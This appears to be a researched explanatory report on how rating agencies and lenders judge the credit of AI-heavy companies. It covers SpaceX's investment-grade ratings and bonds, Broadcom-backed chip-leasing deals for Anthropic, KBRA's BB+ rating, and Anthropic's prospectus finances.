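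### What can cash and a high share price do?

Raising cash can improve a rating a great deal, at least at first. If the invented company sold $40 billion of shares in an IPO, its adjusted debt in the second version would fall from $54 billion to $14 billion. Debt would then be 1.2 times EBITDA, and the starting point would rise from BB to A or A-. That helps explain why the bankers wanted ratings after the listings. But if the company plans to spend the money on data centers within two years, debt rises again in S&P's forecast and most of the benefit disappears.

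If S&P rates a company's business weak or vulnerable, it also generally doesn't subtract cash from debt unless it believes the company will use the cash to repay debt. Even a sounder business gets limited help from cash. The Austrian construction company Strabag had more cash than debt when S&P raised its rating in 2024, but only to BBB+, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Strabag Upgraded To 'BBB+' From 'BBB' On Solid Credit Metrics* (2024).

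The market value of a company's shares doesn't appear in any of the three ratios. A company can't pay interest with a high share price. It has to sell shares first, and then the cash counts. A company worth $1 trillion can raise $20 billion by selling new shares worth 2% of its value. If the price falls by 70%, it has to sell almost 7% to raise the same amount, and buyers may be scarce. The price is most likely to fall when the business is doing badly, which is also when the company most needs the money. Large stakes in other private companies can't replace cash either, because S&P Global Ratings leaves out investments that a company can't sell quickly without a deep discount.

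A high share price still helps in practice. Oracle issued $5 billion of preferred stock that converts into ordinary shares and planned to sell another $20 billion of shares in 2026. Partly because of this, S&P lowered its forecast of Oracle's debt from 4.8 times EBITDA to the mid-4 range. S&P also said Oracle was firmly committed to investment grade, and it expected the company to issue more shares if the rating came under pressure. On the grid, a strong business with aggressive financial risk gets only BB+, so Oracle's willingness to sell shares probably helped it stay at BBB-.

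Companies can also pay staff in shares instead of cash. S&P doesn't deduct pay in shares when it calculates EBITDA, so a company that gives its staff $5 billion in shares has $5 billion more EBITDA by S&P's measure than if it paid them the same amount in cash. If the share price collapsed, employees would probably ask for cash, and EBITDA would fall.

### What did S&P say about AI spending in 2026?

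*AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), which S&P Global Ratings published in August, covers the five hyperscalers and SpaceX. S&P expected all six companies to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. In its models, S&P generally assumed a turning point in 2028, when revenue would grow faster and capital expenditure more slowly.

S&P's spending forecast had risen fast. Earlier in the year, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*, S&P expected the five hyperscalers to spend about $750 billion in 2026 and reach $1 trillion a year by 2029. By August it expected more spending two years sooner, though part of the increase came from including SpaceX. S&P also admitted in July that it had "underestimated the scale of the investments required" at Oracle. This record is a reason to be careful with the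 2028 turning point, which is a modeling assumption that the companies' results don't yet show.

S&P also lacks figures it would normally want. None of the six companies has disclosed what it earns on its AI investment, as 鲍 reported in *标普罕见拉响AI基建信用警报* in September. S&P therefore assumed that the companies probably knew what they were doing and that the investment would pay off. This assumption is easier to accept for Microsoft, which has decades of profits, than it would be for OpenAI or Anthropic.

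S&P set limits on how much debt it would tolerate. It could lower Microsoft's AAA rating if the company's debt, leases and similar obligations exceeded about one year of EBITDA. Oracle's obligations can reach 4.5 times EBITDA before it risks a downgrade, but its next step down is junk. S&P could also cut Oracle's rating if it no longer expected the company's free cash flow to turn positive by fiscal 2029.

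The August report warned that joint ventures, special-purpose vehicles and guarantees were making credit analysis more complex. A special-purpose vehicle is a separate company set up to borrow money and own particular assets, such as chips. AI companies, their suppliers and their landlords also lend to and invest in one another, and guarantee one another's debts. If demand fell and one of them defaulted, the losses could spread to the others. A guarantee that looks manageable in one company's accounts may then come due at the same time as many others.

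Mark Habib, who leads S&P's work on digital infrastructure, said in October that it was "safe to assume" the hyperscalers had more debt than S&P could see, as Jones (2026) reported in *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*. Some obligations don't appear in company reports, and S&P doesn't rate every deal that creates them. Bonds tied to the most aggressive AI borrowers had already fallen sharply, but Habib saw no need to change any ratings yet, because S&P takes a longer view than the market. He said his view could change if the spending became unsustainable, for instance because companies increased it further or competition became too intense.

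## Why did SpaceX get investment-grade ratings within days of listing?

Bankers who wanted investment-grade ratings for OpenAI and Anthropic had a recent precedent in SpaceX. Elon Musk's company launches rockets, sells satellite internet through Starlink, and entered AI by acquiring xAI, another Musk company. In 2025 it lost $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.7 billion. Its shares began trading on June 12, 2026, and on June 18 Moody's rated it Baa1, Fitch BBB+ and S&P BBB, all with stable outlooks, according to Singh's Reuters report, *SpaceX gets investment-grade ratings with stable outlook from top agencies*. Baa1 and BBB+ are equivalent, three notches above junk, and BBB is two notches above.

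The agencies' work took more than six days. The day before trading began, Treasury & Risk (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that SpaceX was telling investors it had already lined up investment-grade ratings from all three agencies. Agencies can give a company informal feedback before publishing a rating. SpaceX also wrote in its prospectus, "We aim to maintain an investment-grade credit rating." This aim isn't binding, but SpaceX backed it with a commitment to keep at least $25 billion in cash.

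The listing then raised about $85.7 billion before fees, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). A week after the shares started trading, the company had $100.8 billion in cash, compared with $29.1 billion of debt in March, so lenders had little reason to worry about the next year or two.

### What persuaded the agencies?

All three agencies gave most weight to the businesses SpaceX had before it moved into AI. Fitch noted that the company had carried more than 80% of all mass launched to orbit since 2023, and that Starlink had over 12 million subscribers by early June, as Asianet Newsable reported. Moody's praised the company's "exceptional franchise strength" and called Starlink its main source of cash. S&P thought that the launch and internet businesses gave SpaceX a solid foundation, and that rivals would find it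 hard to match its reusable rockets.

Moody's rated SpaceX using its method for telecommunications companies because Starlink brings in most of the revenue and earnings, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. That choice matters when treating SpaceX as a precedent for OpenAI and Anthropic, because analysts have decades of experience with companies that collect monthly fees for internet access but almost none with companies that depend on selling AI models.

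SpaceX also rents out computing capacity. Google had agreed to pay it $30 billion through mid-2029, and Anthropic about $45 billion over roughly three years. Moody's cited the two contracts as evidence that SpaceX's AI division could reach a turning point, according to *SpaceX lands investment-grade credit ratings as shares tumble from record high* (Mealha, 2026). Anthropic accounts for about 60% of the $75 billion total, so part of the case for SpaceX's rating depends on Anthropic making its payments.

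The last argument was that SpaceX could stop spending on growth. Free cash flow was minus $14.12 billion in 2025, and a KeyBanc analyst expected about minus $28 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026). The agencies saw this deficit as the result of a choice to spend on growth, since the older businesses could carry on without that spending. Fitch expected the company to put off optional investment if money became hard to raise. SpaceX also had no plans to spend cash on dividends or share buybacks.

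### What were the agencies worried about?

The agencies' main reservation was how much SpaceX was spending on AI. Moody's said that high costs, years of negative free cash flow and very uncertain returns held the rating down. S&P expected the company to spend more than it earned until 2030, with the gap growing sharply in 2027 and again in 2028. It forecast debt of $132 billion in 2028, up from close to zero after subtracting cash, according to a Bloomberg article that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished.

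The cash is weaker protection than it looks. The roughly $75 billion above the $25 billion minimum would cover less than three years of deficits at the 2026 rate, and S&P expected the deficits to grow.

Fitch expected SpaceX to keep its debt within or below management's target of two to three times EBITDA. With the $132 billion of debt that S&P forecast, SpaceX would need at least $44 billion of EBITDA in 2028 to stay within that range, more than twice its 2025 revenue. This is a rough check because the two agencies measure debt differently, but it shows that the agencies are assuming very fast growth, even with Starlink as the foundation.

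Musk was the other concern. He controls the votes, so the board has limited power to restrain him. The company also depends heavily on him, which Fitch called a "key rating constraint". Moody's also warned that delays to the new version of Starship, the company's largest rocket, could hurt growth.

Naveen Sarma, S&P's lead analyst for SpaceX, said the rating meeting was one of the more interesting he had attended in 20 years at the agency. Some investors thought the agencies had been generous. Sal Naro of Coherence Credit Strategies said they were giving SpaceX a lot of credit for things that had yet to happen. John Lloyd, a portfolio manager at Janus Henderson, disagreed. He thought much of the near-term spending would pay off quickly and that the ratings could rise if Musk achieved three quarters of his plans.

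### The $25 billion bond sale

SpaceX used its ratings almost immediately. On June 23 it sold five unsecured bonds, with the terms set out by SpaceX (2026):

| Matures | Amount | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | $7.0 billion | 5.350% |
| 2033 | $6.0 billion | 5.650% |
| 2036 | $6.0 billion | 5.875% |
| 2046 | $2.5 billion | 6.600% |
| 2056 | $3.5 billion | 6.650% |

Together the bonds cost about $1.46 billion a year in interest. SpaceX used most of the money to repay a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan it had taken out in March. Much of that loan had gone to pay off expensive junk debt at Musk's social media and AI companies. Within about four months, long-term investment-grade bonds from a larger company had replaced that junk debt.

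Orders for the bonds peaked at almost $90 billion, then fell to $73 billion by the time the banks set the final price. The final orders were just under three times the amount on sale, compared with an average of about four times for investment-grade deals in 2026, according to a Bloomberg article in Treasury & Risk (2026). Investors were keenest on the five-year bond, which exposed them to the company's plans for the shortest time.

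Investors also asked for more interest than borrowers with these ratings usually pay. The ten-year bond paid 1.40 percentage points more than US government bonds, about 0.4 points above the average for BBB borrowers. It paid roughly half a point more than the ten-year bonds of Intel, which had a similar rating, according to Quartz (2026). On the $6 billion ten-year bond, the extra 0.4 points come to $24 million a year, which SpaceX can easily afford.

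### Did investors accept the ratings?

The price of SpaceX's bonds began to fall almost immediately. SpaceX issued its 30-year bond at a spread of 1.75 percentage points, and within three days one large dealer was quoting a spread up to 0.28 points wider. Nvidia had sold $25 billion of bonds the same month, and the spreads on its long bonds had widened by only about 0.08 points, according to a Bloomberg article on Advisor Perspectives (2026).

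By June 26, the spreads on SpaceX's 20-year and 30-year bonds were 1.93 and 2.01 points, compared with 1.67 for the average BB bond, which is junk, according to 鲍 in *IPO后又天量发债“惹毛”市场，SpaceX债券直逼“垃圾级”，跌速之快让交易员惊讶*. SpaceX's ten-year bond is a fairer comparison, because most junk bonds mature within ten years and investors usually want a wider spread for lending longer. Its spread was a little over 1.6 points, almost the same as the average BB bond's, although S&P had rated SpaceX three notches above BB and Moody's and Fitch had rated it four notches above.

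Several things other than the risk of default pushed the bonds' prices down. Traders thought many buyers had wanted a quick profit and sold at the same time when they didn't get one. SpaceX's shares had lost over $600 billion of value in the days before the sale, and investors expected the company to borrow much more. The early losses were small, about $400 million, or 1.6%, on $25 billion of bonds.

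The quick sellers had presumably gone by autumn, but spreads kept widening. Eastmoney's *SpaceX债券下跌 市场担忧其进一步举债令信用风险指标恶化* (2026) reported that the spread on the 20-year bond reached 2.64 points on October 21. SpaceX had just announced better results than analysts expected, along with heavy investment that pointed to more borrowing. If government bond yields stay the same, the rise in the spread since late June means a loss of 7% to 8% on a bond of that length. Even with good results, new debt would compete with the existing bonds for repayment.

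In the same month SpaceX borrowed another $40 billion, mostly to buy chips, in a private deal led by the investment firm Apollo and Goldman Sachs. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread*, reported expected rates of about 7.75% on a part backed by chips and 8.3% on the lowest-rated part. The most expensive slice ended up costing as much as 8.75%, according to Hoffman (2026), in *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX’s debt*. In June the company's most expensive bond had cost 6.65%. The average US junk bond yielded 8.21% at the time, so SpaceX was paying junk rates on some of its debt. (Private lenders usually charge more because they can't easily sell their loans, and the slices may rank below SpaceX's bonds, so the rates aren't a direct measure of the company's credit.)

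MarketWatch's *Musk says SpaceX landed a $40 billion debt deal* (2026) reported that Musk, in a post on X, credited the investment-grade rating and SpaceX's variety of businesses for allowing it to raise the $40 billion. He may well be right, since SpaceX borrowed $65 billion in five months, which would have been very hard in the junk market. Investors relied on the ratings to decide whether they could lend, but judged for themselves what interest rate to charge. OpenAI and Anthropic might have to pay more than SpaceX even with investment-grade ratings, because neither has a business like Starlink.

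### Other companies waited longer

Most fast-growing technology companies took many years to get where SpaceX got in six days:

| Company | Listed | First investment-grade rating from S&P |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 2002 | 2021 |
| Tesla | 2010 | 2022 |
| Meta | 2012 | 2022 |
| SpaceX | 2026 | 2026 |

Tesla is the closest comparison, as another Musk company with ambitious plans and expensive factories. S&P first rated it B- in 2014, and for several years it had far more debt than cash. It reached investment grade only after it began producing billions of dollars of free cash flow a year. Moody's still rated it Baa3 in June 2026, two notches below SpaceX, and Musk called that rating "ridiculously low".

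Meta waited ten years for public ratings because it was very profitable and had little need to borrow. It didn't ask for them until its first bond sale, when S&P gave it AA-, so the wait isn't evidence that agencies were strict. Nvidia is a more useful comparison. Moody's first rated the chipmaker about a decade ago, at Baa1, the grade it later gave SpaceX. By then Nvidia had been public for 16 years, had little debt and earned more than $1 billion of free cash flow a year.

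CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, is the AI business most like SpaceX's computing division. It listed in March 2025, and S&P rated it B+ that May, five notches below SpaceX's BBB. CoreWeave had $25.9 billion of contracted future revenue, much of it from customers that had to pay whether or not they used the chips. But it expected large cash deficits, and Microsoft had provided 62% of its revenue in 2024, according to *CoreWeave receives ’B+’ issuer credit rating at S&P* (2025). S&P also expected bigger cloud companies to catch up with CoreWeave's technology.

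Davis Hebert, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, thought SpaceX's contracts with Google and Anthropic alone would probably have been enough for investment grade. CoreWeave's rating is a reason to doubt that, because S&P put the company well into junk even though it also had long contracts with large customers. SpaceX's cash and older businesses must account for much of the difference between the two companies' ratings.

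### How similar are OpenAI and Anthropic?

A banker could fairly point to these similarities:

- **Growth and spending.** All three companies are growing fast and spending heavily on AI computing before they know what it will earn.
- **Money from shareholders.** Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion, almost as much as SpaceX's, and both companies can sell more shares while their prices stay high. OpenAI could raise a similar sum if it lists in 2027.
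- **A short public record.** The agencies rated SpaceX without years of published accounts, so a lack of history needn't rule out investment grade.

The differences mostly favor SpaceX:

- **Other income.** SpaceX has Starlink and its rockets to fall back on. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on persuading customers to pay more for their AI models, as GlobalCapital pointed out.
- **Competition.** No other company launches nearly as much as SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other, with Google, and with cheaper Chinese models.
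- **Computing contracts.** The $45 billion contract brings money into SpaceX and takes it out of Anthropic. It supports the rating of one company and weighs on the other's.
- **Freedom to slow down.** SpaceX can delay data centers and keep its satellite customers. An AI developer that cuts its computing may lose its best models and the customers who pay for them, and Anthropic has already signed contracts running to 2045.
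- **Promises to lenders.** SpaceX stated its aim of staying investment grade in its prospectus. Anthropic's prospectus said almost nothing on the subject, 董 reported, although its credit line gives it reasons to want the rating.
- **Dependence on one person.** Here SpaceX is weaker. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has an owner with Musk's control over the votes.

*SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips* (Hoffman, 2026) placed SpaceX between mature companies such as Google and Meta and startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The ratings fit that order, since KBRA rated Anthropic BB+, two notches below S&P's rating of SpaceX and three above the B+ that S&P gave CoreWeave.

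## How did Anthropic pay for chips before it had a public rating?

Anthropic needed chips before any of the three main agencies had rated it, so it relied on the credit of its chip supplier, Broadcom. In June 2026 a group of lenders committed about $35 billion to buy chips for Anthropic to lease, and Broadcom promised to cover most of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The people working on the deal called it "Big Sky". Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised the investors, described it as the largest private financing ever. In October Broadcom, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced a second deal, for $63 billion.

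### The June deal, step by step

The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google developed and Broadcom produces with it. Anthropic doesn't own them, and it didn't borrow the money for them itself. The deal works like this:

1. Atlas SP Partners, a lending business that belongs to Apollo, set up a special-purpose vehicle.
2. The vehicle raised about $35 billion from Apollo, Blackstone, banks and other investors, nearly all of it as debt.
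3. The vehicle buys racks of TPUs over time, and the lenders hand over their money in stages to match.
4. It leases the racks to Anthropic for five years. The data center company Fluidstack provides the sites.
5. Anthropic pays rent, and the vehicle uses the rent to pay interest and repay its lenders.

The debt has three tranches, or layers, which differ in who gets paid first and in whether Broadcom stands behind them. The Paypers, a payments news site that drew on the Financial Times, gave the terms:

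| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Does Broadcom back it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes, sold to banks | about $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes |
| Senior notes, sold to other investors | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| Junior debt | about $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If government bonds yielded a little over 4%, the three tranches together cost about $2.1 billion a year, an average of 6%, once the vehicle has drawn all the money. SpaceX, which had investment-grade ratings, paid 5.35% on a five-year bond later the same month. By this rough comparison, Anthropic's lack of a good public rating cost it about 0.65 percentage points, or $225 million a year, which is small for a company whose revenue had reached tens of billions of dollars.

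The lenders accepted some unusual conditions. They didn't get an early look at the accounts Anthropic was preparing for its IPO. They also had to keep money ready for later stages and earn less on it until then, and some investors turned the deal down for that reason.

Outsiders had even less information about the arrangement. Broadcom (2026) described it in its quarterly report but called Anthropic only "a customer", although its press release that day named Anthropic. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors traced the vehicle through filings by Google, Broadcom, Apollo and Athene (Apollo's insurance business). Anthropic had no public filings of its own until October.

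### Who loses if Anthropic stops paying?

Broadcom, the stronger company, has provided a backstop, a promise to cover any rent Anthropic fails to pay over the five-year leases, up to a maximum of $29 billion. The amount at risk rises as racks arrive and falls as Anthropic pays. The maximum is slightly below the $30 billion of senior debt, probably because Anthropic will have paid some rent before the last racks are in place.

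The backstop must cover most of the principal as well as interest, because its maximum is $29 billion and five years of interest on $30 billion would be less than $9 billion. The Paypers described it as covering interest payments.

If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the racks sold. If the chips sold for less than the vehicle owed, Broadcom would make up the difference for the senior lenders, according to Capacity's *Inside the $35bn deal* (2026).

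Suppose Anthropic stops paying when the vehicle still owes $20 billion to senior lenders and $3 billion to junior lenders. These invented figures leave out selling costs and anything the vehicle could recover from Anthropic:

| The chips sell for | Junior lenders lose | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $21.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $0 | $0 |
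| $12 billion | $3 billion | $8 billion | $0 |

The vehicle's shareholders lose money first, because they get only what is left after all the lenders are repaid. The junior lenders lose next, followed by Broadcom. The senior lenders lose money only if the chips sell for too little and Broadcom can't pay.

Nobody knows what five-year-old or even two-year-old TPUs will be worth, and lenders disagree about how fast AI chips lose value. Anthropic is also most likely to miss its rent when demand for AI has dropped, and then many companies would be selling chips and few would want them. Broadcom's own sales would probably be falling too.

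The junior lenders have some protection that the table leaves out. Anthropic can't serve its customers without computing capacity, so it has a strong reason to pay for its chips before it pays other debts. Under US law, a bankrupt company that wants to keep leased equipment generally has to keep up the payments. That helps lenders to the vehicle, but it's a disadvantage for future buyers of ordinary Anthropic bonds, who may have to wait for their interest.

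### What did the missing guarantee cost?

The $4.5 billion of junior debt costs 2.75 percentage points more than the $24 billion of senior notes, or about $124 million more a year. The vehicle also sold the junior debt at a discount, for 98 or 99 cents on the dollar. Over five years, the discount adds a quarter to half a point a year to the lenders' return, which raises the extra cost to between $135 million and $146 million a year.

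Anthropic's credit doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if Broadcom had backed nobody, junior lenders would have asked for more than senior lenders because they are repaid only after $30 billion of other debt. In a default with the full $34.5 billion outstanding, the junior lenders would lose everything if the chips were worth just 13% less than the debt.

In late June the average BB junk bond paid roughly 6%, which was 1.67 points more than government bonds and only about a quarter of a point more than the senior notes. If lenders had treated Anthropic as a typical BB company and nothing else had mattered, the junior debt should have cost far less than 8.5%. The rest of the gap between the senior and junior rates must come from the junior debt's low ranking, the difficulty of selling private debt, the uncertain value of the chips, the missing accounts and perhaps some lenders' view that Anthropic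 was riskier than BB.

The value of Broadcom's backstop on the senior debt is harder to estimate. If that $24 billion had also cost 8.5%, interest would have been $660 million a year higher. The backstop saved less than that, because the senior lenders would have had the first claim on the chips anyway. Even half of the $660 million would be more than twice the extra cost of the junior debt.

### How did KBRA arrive at BB+?

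The junior lenders depended directly on Anthropic, so they needed an assessment of its creditworthiness. KBRA provided one in June, a BB+ rating with a stable outlook, which the Financial Times disclosed in October. KBRA classes BB companies as low quality, with a moderate risk of losses for lenders.

Anthropic gave KBRA four kinds of figures, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026):

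- revenue
- adjusted operating income, a measure of profit that leaves out some costs
- annualized revenue for the first quarter of 2026
- an internal forecast for the second quarter

Anthropic didn't provide EBITDA or free cash flow, which analysts need to calculate all three of the main debt ratios S&P uses. KBRA's analysts had to estimate them from assumptions and used a risk score instead of a full financial model.

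A full model forecasts a company's revenue, costs, investment and debt year by year, and analysts can use it to test what happens if growth slows or chips cost more. A score presumably combines grades for broader features, such as the company's size and market position, into a rating. That can be a sensible way to compare companies, but it's much less useful for estimating when one might run out of cash.

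Free cash flow was probably the more serious gap in the figures KBRA received, which covered what Anthropic was doing well but left out most of what worries lenders. An AI company can have fast-growing revenue and an adjusted profit while spending far more cash than it takes in, because operating income doesn't include the full cost of new equipment in the year the company pays for it.

Anthropic's revenue forecast turned out to be cautious. 许 reported that the company told KBRA to expect $10.9 billion in the second quarter and that the actual figure was $11.5 billion. Revenue then rose by nearly half, to $16.8 billion, in the third quarter. Revenue alone would have given an analyst a reason to raise the rating by the autumn.

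KBRA also lacked the detailed terms of the convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, that Anthropic might issue to help pay for leasing chips. Anthropic might issue up to $42 billion of them, and it had no debt on its own balance sheet at the end of June, so the notes could change its finances a great deal. Private ratings from smaller agencies have critics in general, but the missing figures are enough reason to treat BB+ as a rough estimate. With full information, KBRA might have rated Anthropic one notch higher or several notches lower.

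Anthropic had no debt in June. The vehicle let Anthropic avoid borrowing in its own name, but most of the obligation will still count toward its debt ratios as the leases start.

### The second deal

EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reported that the first version of the next deal was for $60 billion. On October 2 banks were arranging $42 billion of senior debt with Broadcom's support and $18 billion of junior debt. Blackstone planned to provide $9 billion of the junior debt from its own funds and find other lenders for the rest.

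By October 26, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, the total had grown to $63 billion. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a similar structure. A new vehicle will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. The three banks are arranging the senior loans, which have the first claim on the equipment. Blackstone is the only firm committed to making junior loans.

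Broadcom is providing "residual value support" equal to the senior debt, which means it promises to pay the difference if the equipment sells for less than the agreed amount. For a senior lender, the result should be much the same as in the first deal.

Two people familiar with the deal put the senior debt at about $43.5 billion, according to a Reuters article in KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion to finance Broadcom AI*. That leaves up to $19.5 billion for the junior layer, though part of it may be equity. The two deals compare as follows:

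| | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| Total | about $35 billion | $63 billion |
| Senior debt | $30 billion | about $43.5 billion |
| Broadcom's support | up to $29 billion | about $43.5 billion |
| Junior layer | about $4.5 billion | up to $19.5 billion |
| Junior share of the total | 13% | up to 31% |
| Cost of the junior debt | 8.5% | reportedly over 10% |

The junior layer is about four times as large as it was in June, and its share of the total has more than doubled. Much more of the lenders' money therefore depends on Anthropic's own credit, and the company has more to gain from a better rating.

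The only yield reported for the second deal is more than 10%, and the evidence for it is thin. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Offers Blackstone Over 10% Yield on a Junk-Rated Chip Deal* (2026) repeated the figure from a post on X. It is plausible, since SpaceX, which had better ratings and safer businesses, was paying up to 8.75% on private debt that autumn. At 10%, $19.5 billion would cost $1.95 billion a year. The first deal's junior debt yielded at most about 9% after the discount, so the difference would be at least $195 million a year. The price of the senior debt was not public.

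There was no public sign by early December that the deal had closed. The lenders announced in October that they had committed the money, which normally binds them to lend if the contract's conditions are met. But the first equipment isn't due until 2027, so the vehicle will probably draw most of the money over the following years, as in the first deal.

### How much can Broadcom take on?

Broadcom supports these deals because they help it sell chips. The vehicle pays for the equipment up front, and Broadcom pays under the backstop only if something goes wrong. In the quarter to May 3, Broadcom's chip division kept about 70 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of its products. Margins on complete racks are probably lower, but a company with margins anywhere close to 70% can afford to take some risk for an extra sale.

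Broadcom's chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, said in September that the company was helping two leading AI labs "bridge the gap" between their current cash flow and the upfront investment they needed, SiliconANGLE reported. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, expected AI revenue to double to $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and double again the year after. Those forecasts depend partly on whether customers such as Anthropic can find the money.

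The convertible notes would increase Broadcom's involvement, because it would be lending to Anthropic directly. According to Rijo's account of the prospectus exhibits, the interest rate is 9%, so interest on the full $42 billion would cost Anthropic $3.78 billion a year. These notes are separate from the $42 billion of senior debt in the early reports of the second deal. Convertible notes usually pay less interest than ordinary loans because the lender may profit from the shares, so 9% is high unless the conversion terms favor Anthropic.

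The notes also make Broadcom's risk harder to measure. Each time Anthropic pays rent, the amount Broadcom may owe the vehicle's lenders under the backstop goes down. But if Anthropic borrows the rent money from Broadcom, it owes Broadcom more. The lenders become safer, while Broadcom exchanges some of the risk of having to pay them for the risk that Anthropic won't repay it.

The maximum amounts add up to $114.5 billion: $29 billion from the first deal, $43.5 billion from the second and $42 billion of notes. Broadcom will probably never have all of that at risk at once, because the equipment arrives at different times and money from the notes may pay some of the rent it guarantees. Still, the sum is large even for Broadcom. On May 3 it had $19.6 billion of cash and $66.7 billion of debt, and its operations had generated $18.8 billion of cash in the previous six months.

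Broadcom also had $128 billion of binding purchase commitments, mainly for inventory, nearly all of it due in fiscal 2027 and 2028. If a big AI customer failed, Broadcom might have to pay lenders on the customer's behalf while taking delivery of parts for chips that nobody had ordered. It could probably resell some of the parts and chips to other customers, unless the whole industry was cutting back.

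S&P considered the first deal slightly negative for Broadcom's own credit. KSL reported that Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that the risk would grow if it did several such deals in a short time. The second deal came less than five months after the first and was nearly twice the size.

Broadcom launched its financing program with Apollo and Blackstone in June to provide more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for AI labs (Broadcom 2026), with a target date of 2028 (Apollo 2026). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The first $35 billion paid for a little over one gigawatt, so 20 gigawatts at a similar price would cost about $700 billion. If Broadcom backed the same share as in June, it would have to guarantee more than $550 billion, and no lender would believe it could pay that much.

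The two chip deals total $98 billion, about a ninth of the $900.9 billion of commitments that Radar Digital reported from the prospectus. Anthropic can find other partners with strong credit, and it can pay part of the cost from revenue and share sales. But as its spending grows, it will have to borrow more on its own credit.

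## Can Anthropic meet its commitments, and what rating do lenders expect?

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and added third-quarter results and a larger total of commitments before the final version of November 19. By these figures, it has enough money to cover the next year's payments several times over. It would need about three times its autumn 2026 sales to pay the bills due by 2030 out of revenue. Most investors who have given a view expect a rating in the BB range, just below investment grade.

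### Revenue, costs and cash

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, up 1,300% from a year earlier (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). Early reports put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, and the amended filing put it at $16.956 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

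The table combines these figures with Anthropic's operating results and its revenue per dollar spent on computing, a ratio that the research firm Sacra took from the filing. The first-quarter column and the two cost lines are calculated from the other numbers.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.8 billion | $11.5 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
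| Revenue per dollar of computing | | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Computing costs | | $5.5 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Other operating costs | | $5.0 billion | $7.7 billion |

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter and grew by 47% in the third. In the third quarter, costs rose by $7 billion while revenue rose by $5.5 billion, and the company returned to an operating loss. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) also covers this change.

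Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It blamed the loss mostly on $5 billion of short-term computing capacity, which costs more than capacity under long contracts. If that capacity had been 12% cheaper, there would have been no loss. But computing accounts for only part of the rise in costs. All other costs, from salaries to marketing, rose by $2.7 billion in three months.

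A rating agency would probably view the quarter more favorably than these accounts suggest. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic also reported an adjusted operating margin of 11%. That is a profit of about $1.9 billion, roughly $2.4 billion better than the official result. The adjusted figure presumably excludes the expense of share-based pay, which S&P doesn't deduct from EBITDA either.

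Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, put Anthropic's cash flow for the first half at positive $3.9 billion, despite an operating loss of about $0.7 billion. By his count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion. SpaceX's free cash flow deficit was larger than that in 2025 alone.

Anthropic's good cash flow may not last, because it pays for infrastructure before the new capacity brings in revenue. In the filing, Anthropic warned of "a significant use of net cash in operating and investing activities", as quoted in EconoTimes' *FT: Blackstone Says Anthropic Could Get Below-Investment-Grade Rating After IPO* (2026).

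### The $104 billion loss and the debt to Amazon

AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, against $33.2 billion of revenue. About $94 billion of the loss involved no cash and came mainly from a loan that Amazon made to Anthropic when Anthropic was worth far less.

The loan takes the form of convertible notes. Amazon lent $6.2 billion and can turn the notes into 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each, according to Cape Fear Advisors. At the IPO price of $83 those shares were worth $152.8 billion. Accounting rules make Anthropic record the notes at their current value, so when the company becomes more valuable, it books a loss. A lender can ignore most of this, since Anthropic will pay Amazon in shares. (About $8.5 billion of the nine-month loss came from neither operations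 nor these charges, and a lender would want to know what it was.)

Anthropic's prospectus lists $6.2 billion of current debt on June 30, all of it owed to Amazon, 董 reported. In October, before the prospectus came out, 许 had reported that Anthropic had no debt on its balance sheet at the end of June, which was wrong or at least incomplete. People who said there was no debt may have thought of the Amazon notes as future shares.

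Some of Amazon's convertible notes converted into shares at the IPO. A 12% cap on Amazon's ownership stops it from converting the rest at once, so about $5.2 billion was still outstanding afterward. Amazon can convert more each quarter as room opens under the cap, and Anthropic must repay whatever is left in cash when the notes mature. Even repaying the full $5.2 billion would take only a small share of Anthropic's cash, which is well over $100 billion.

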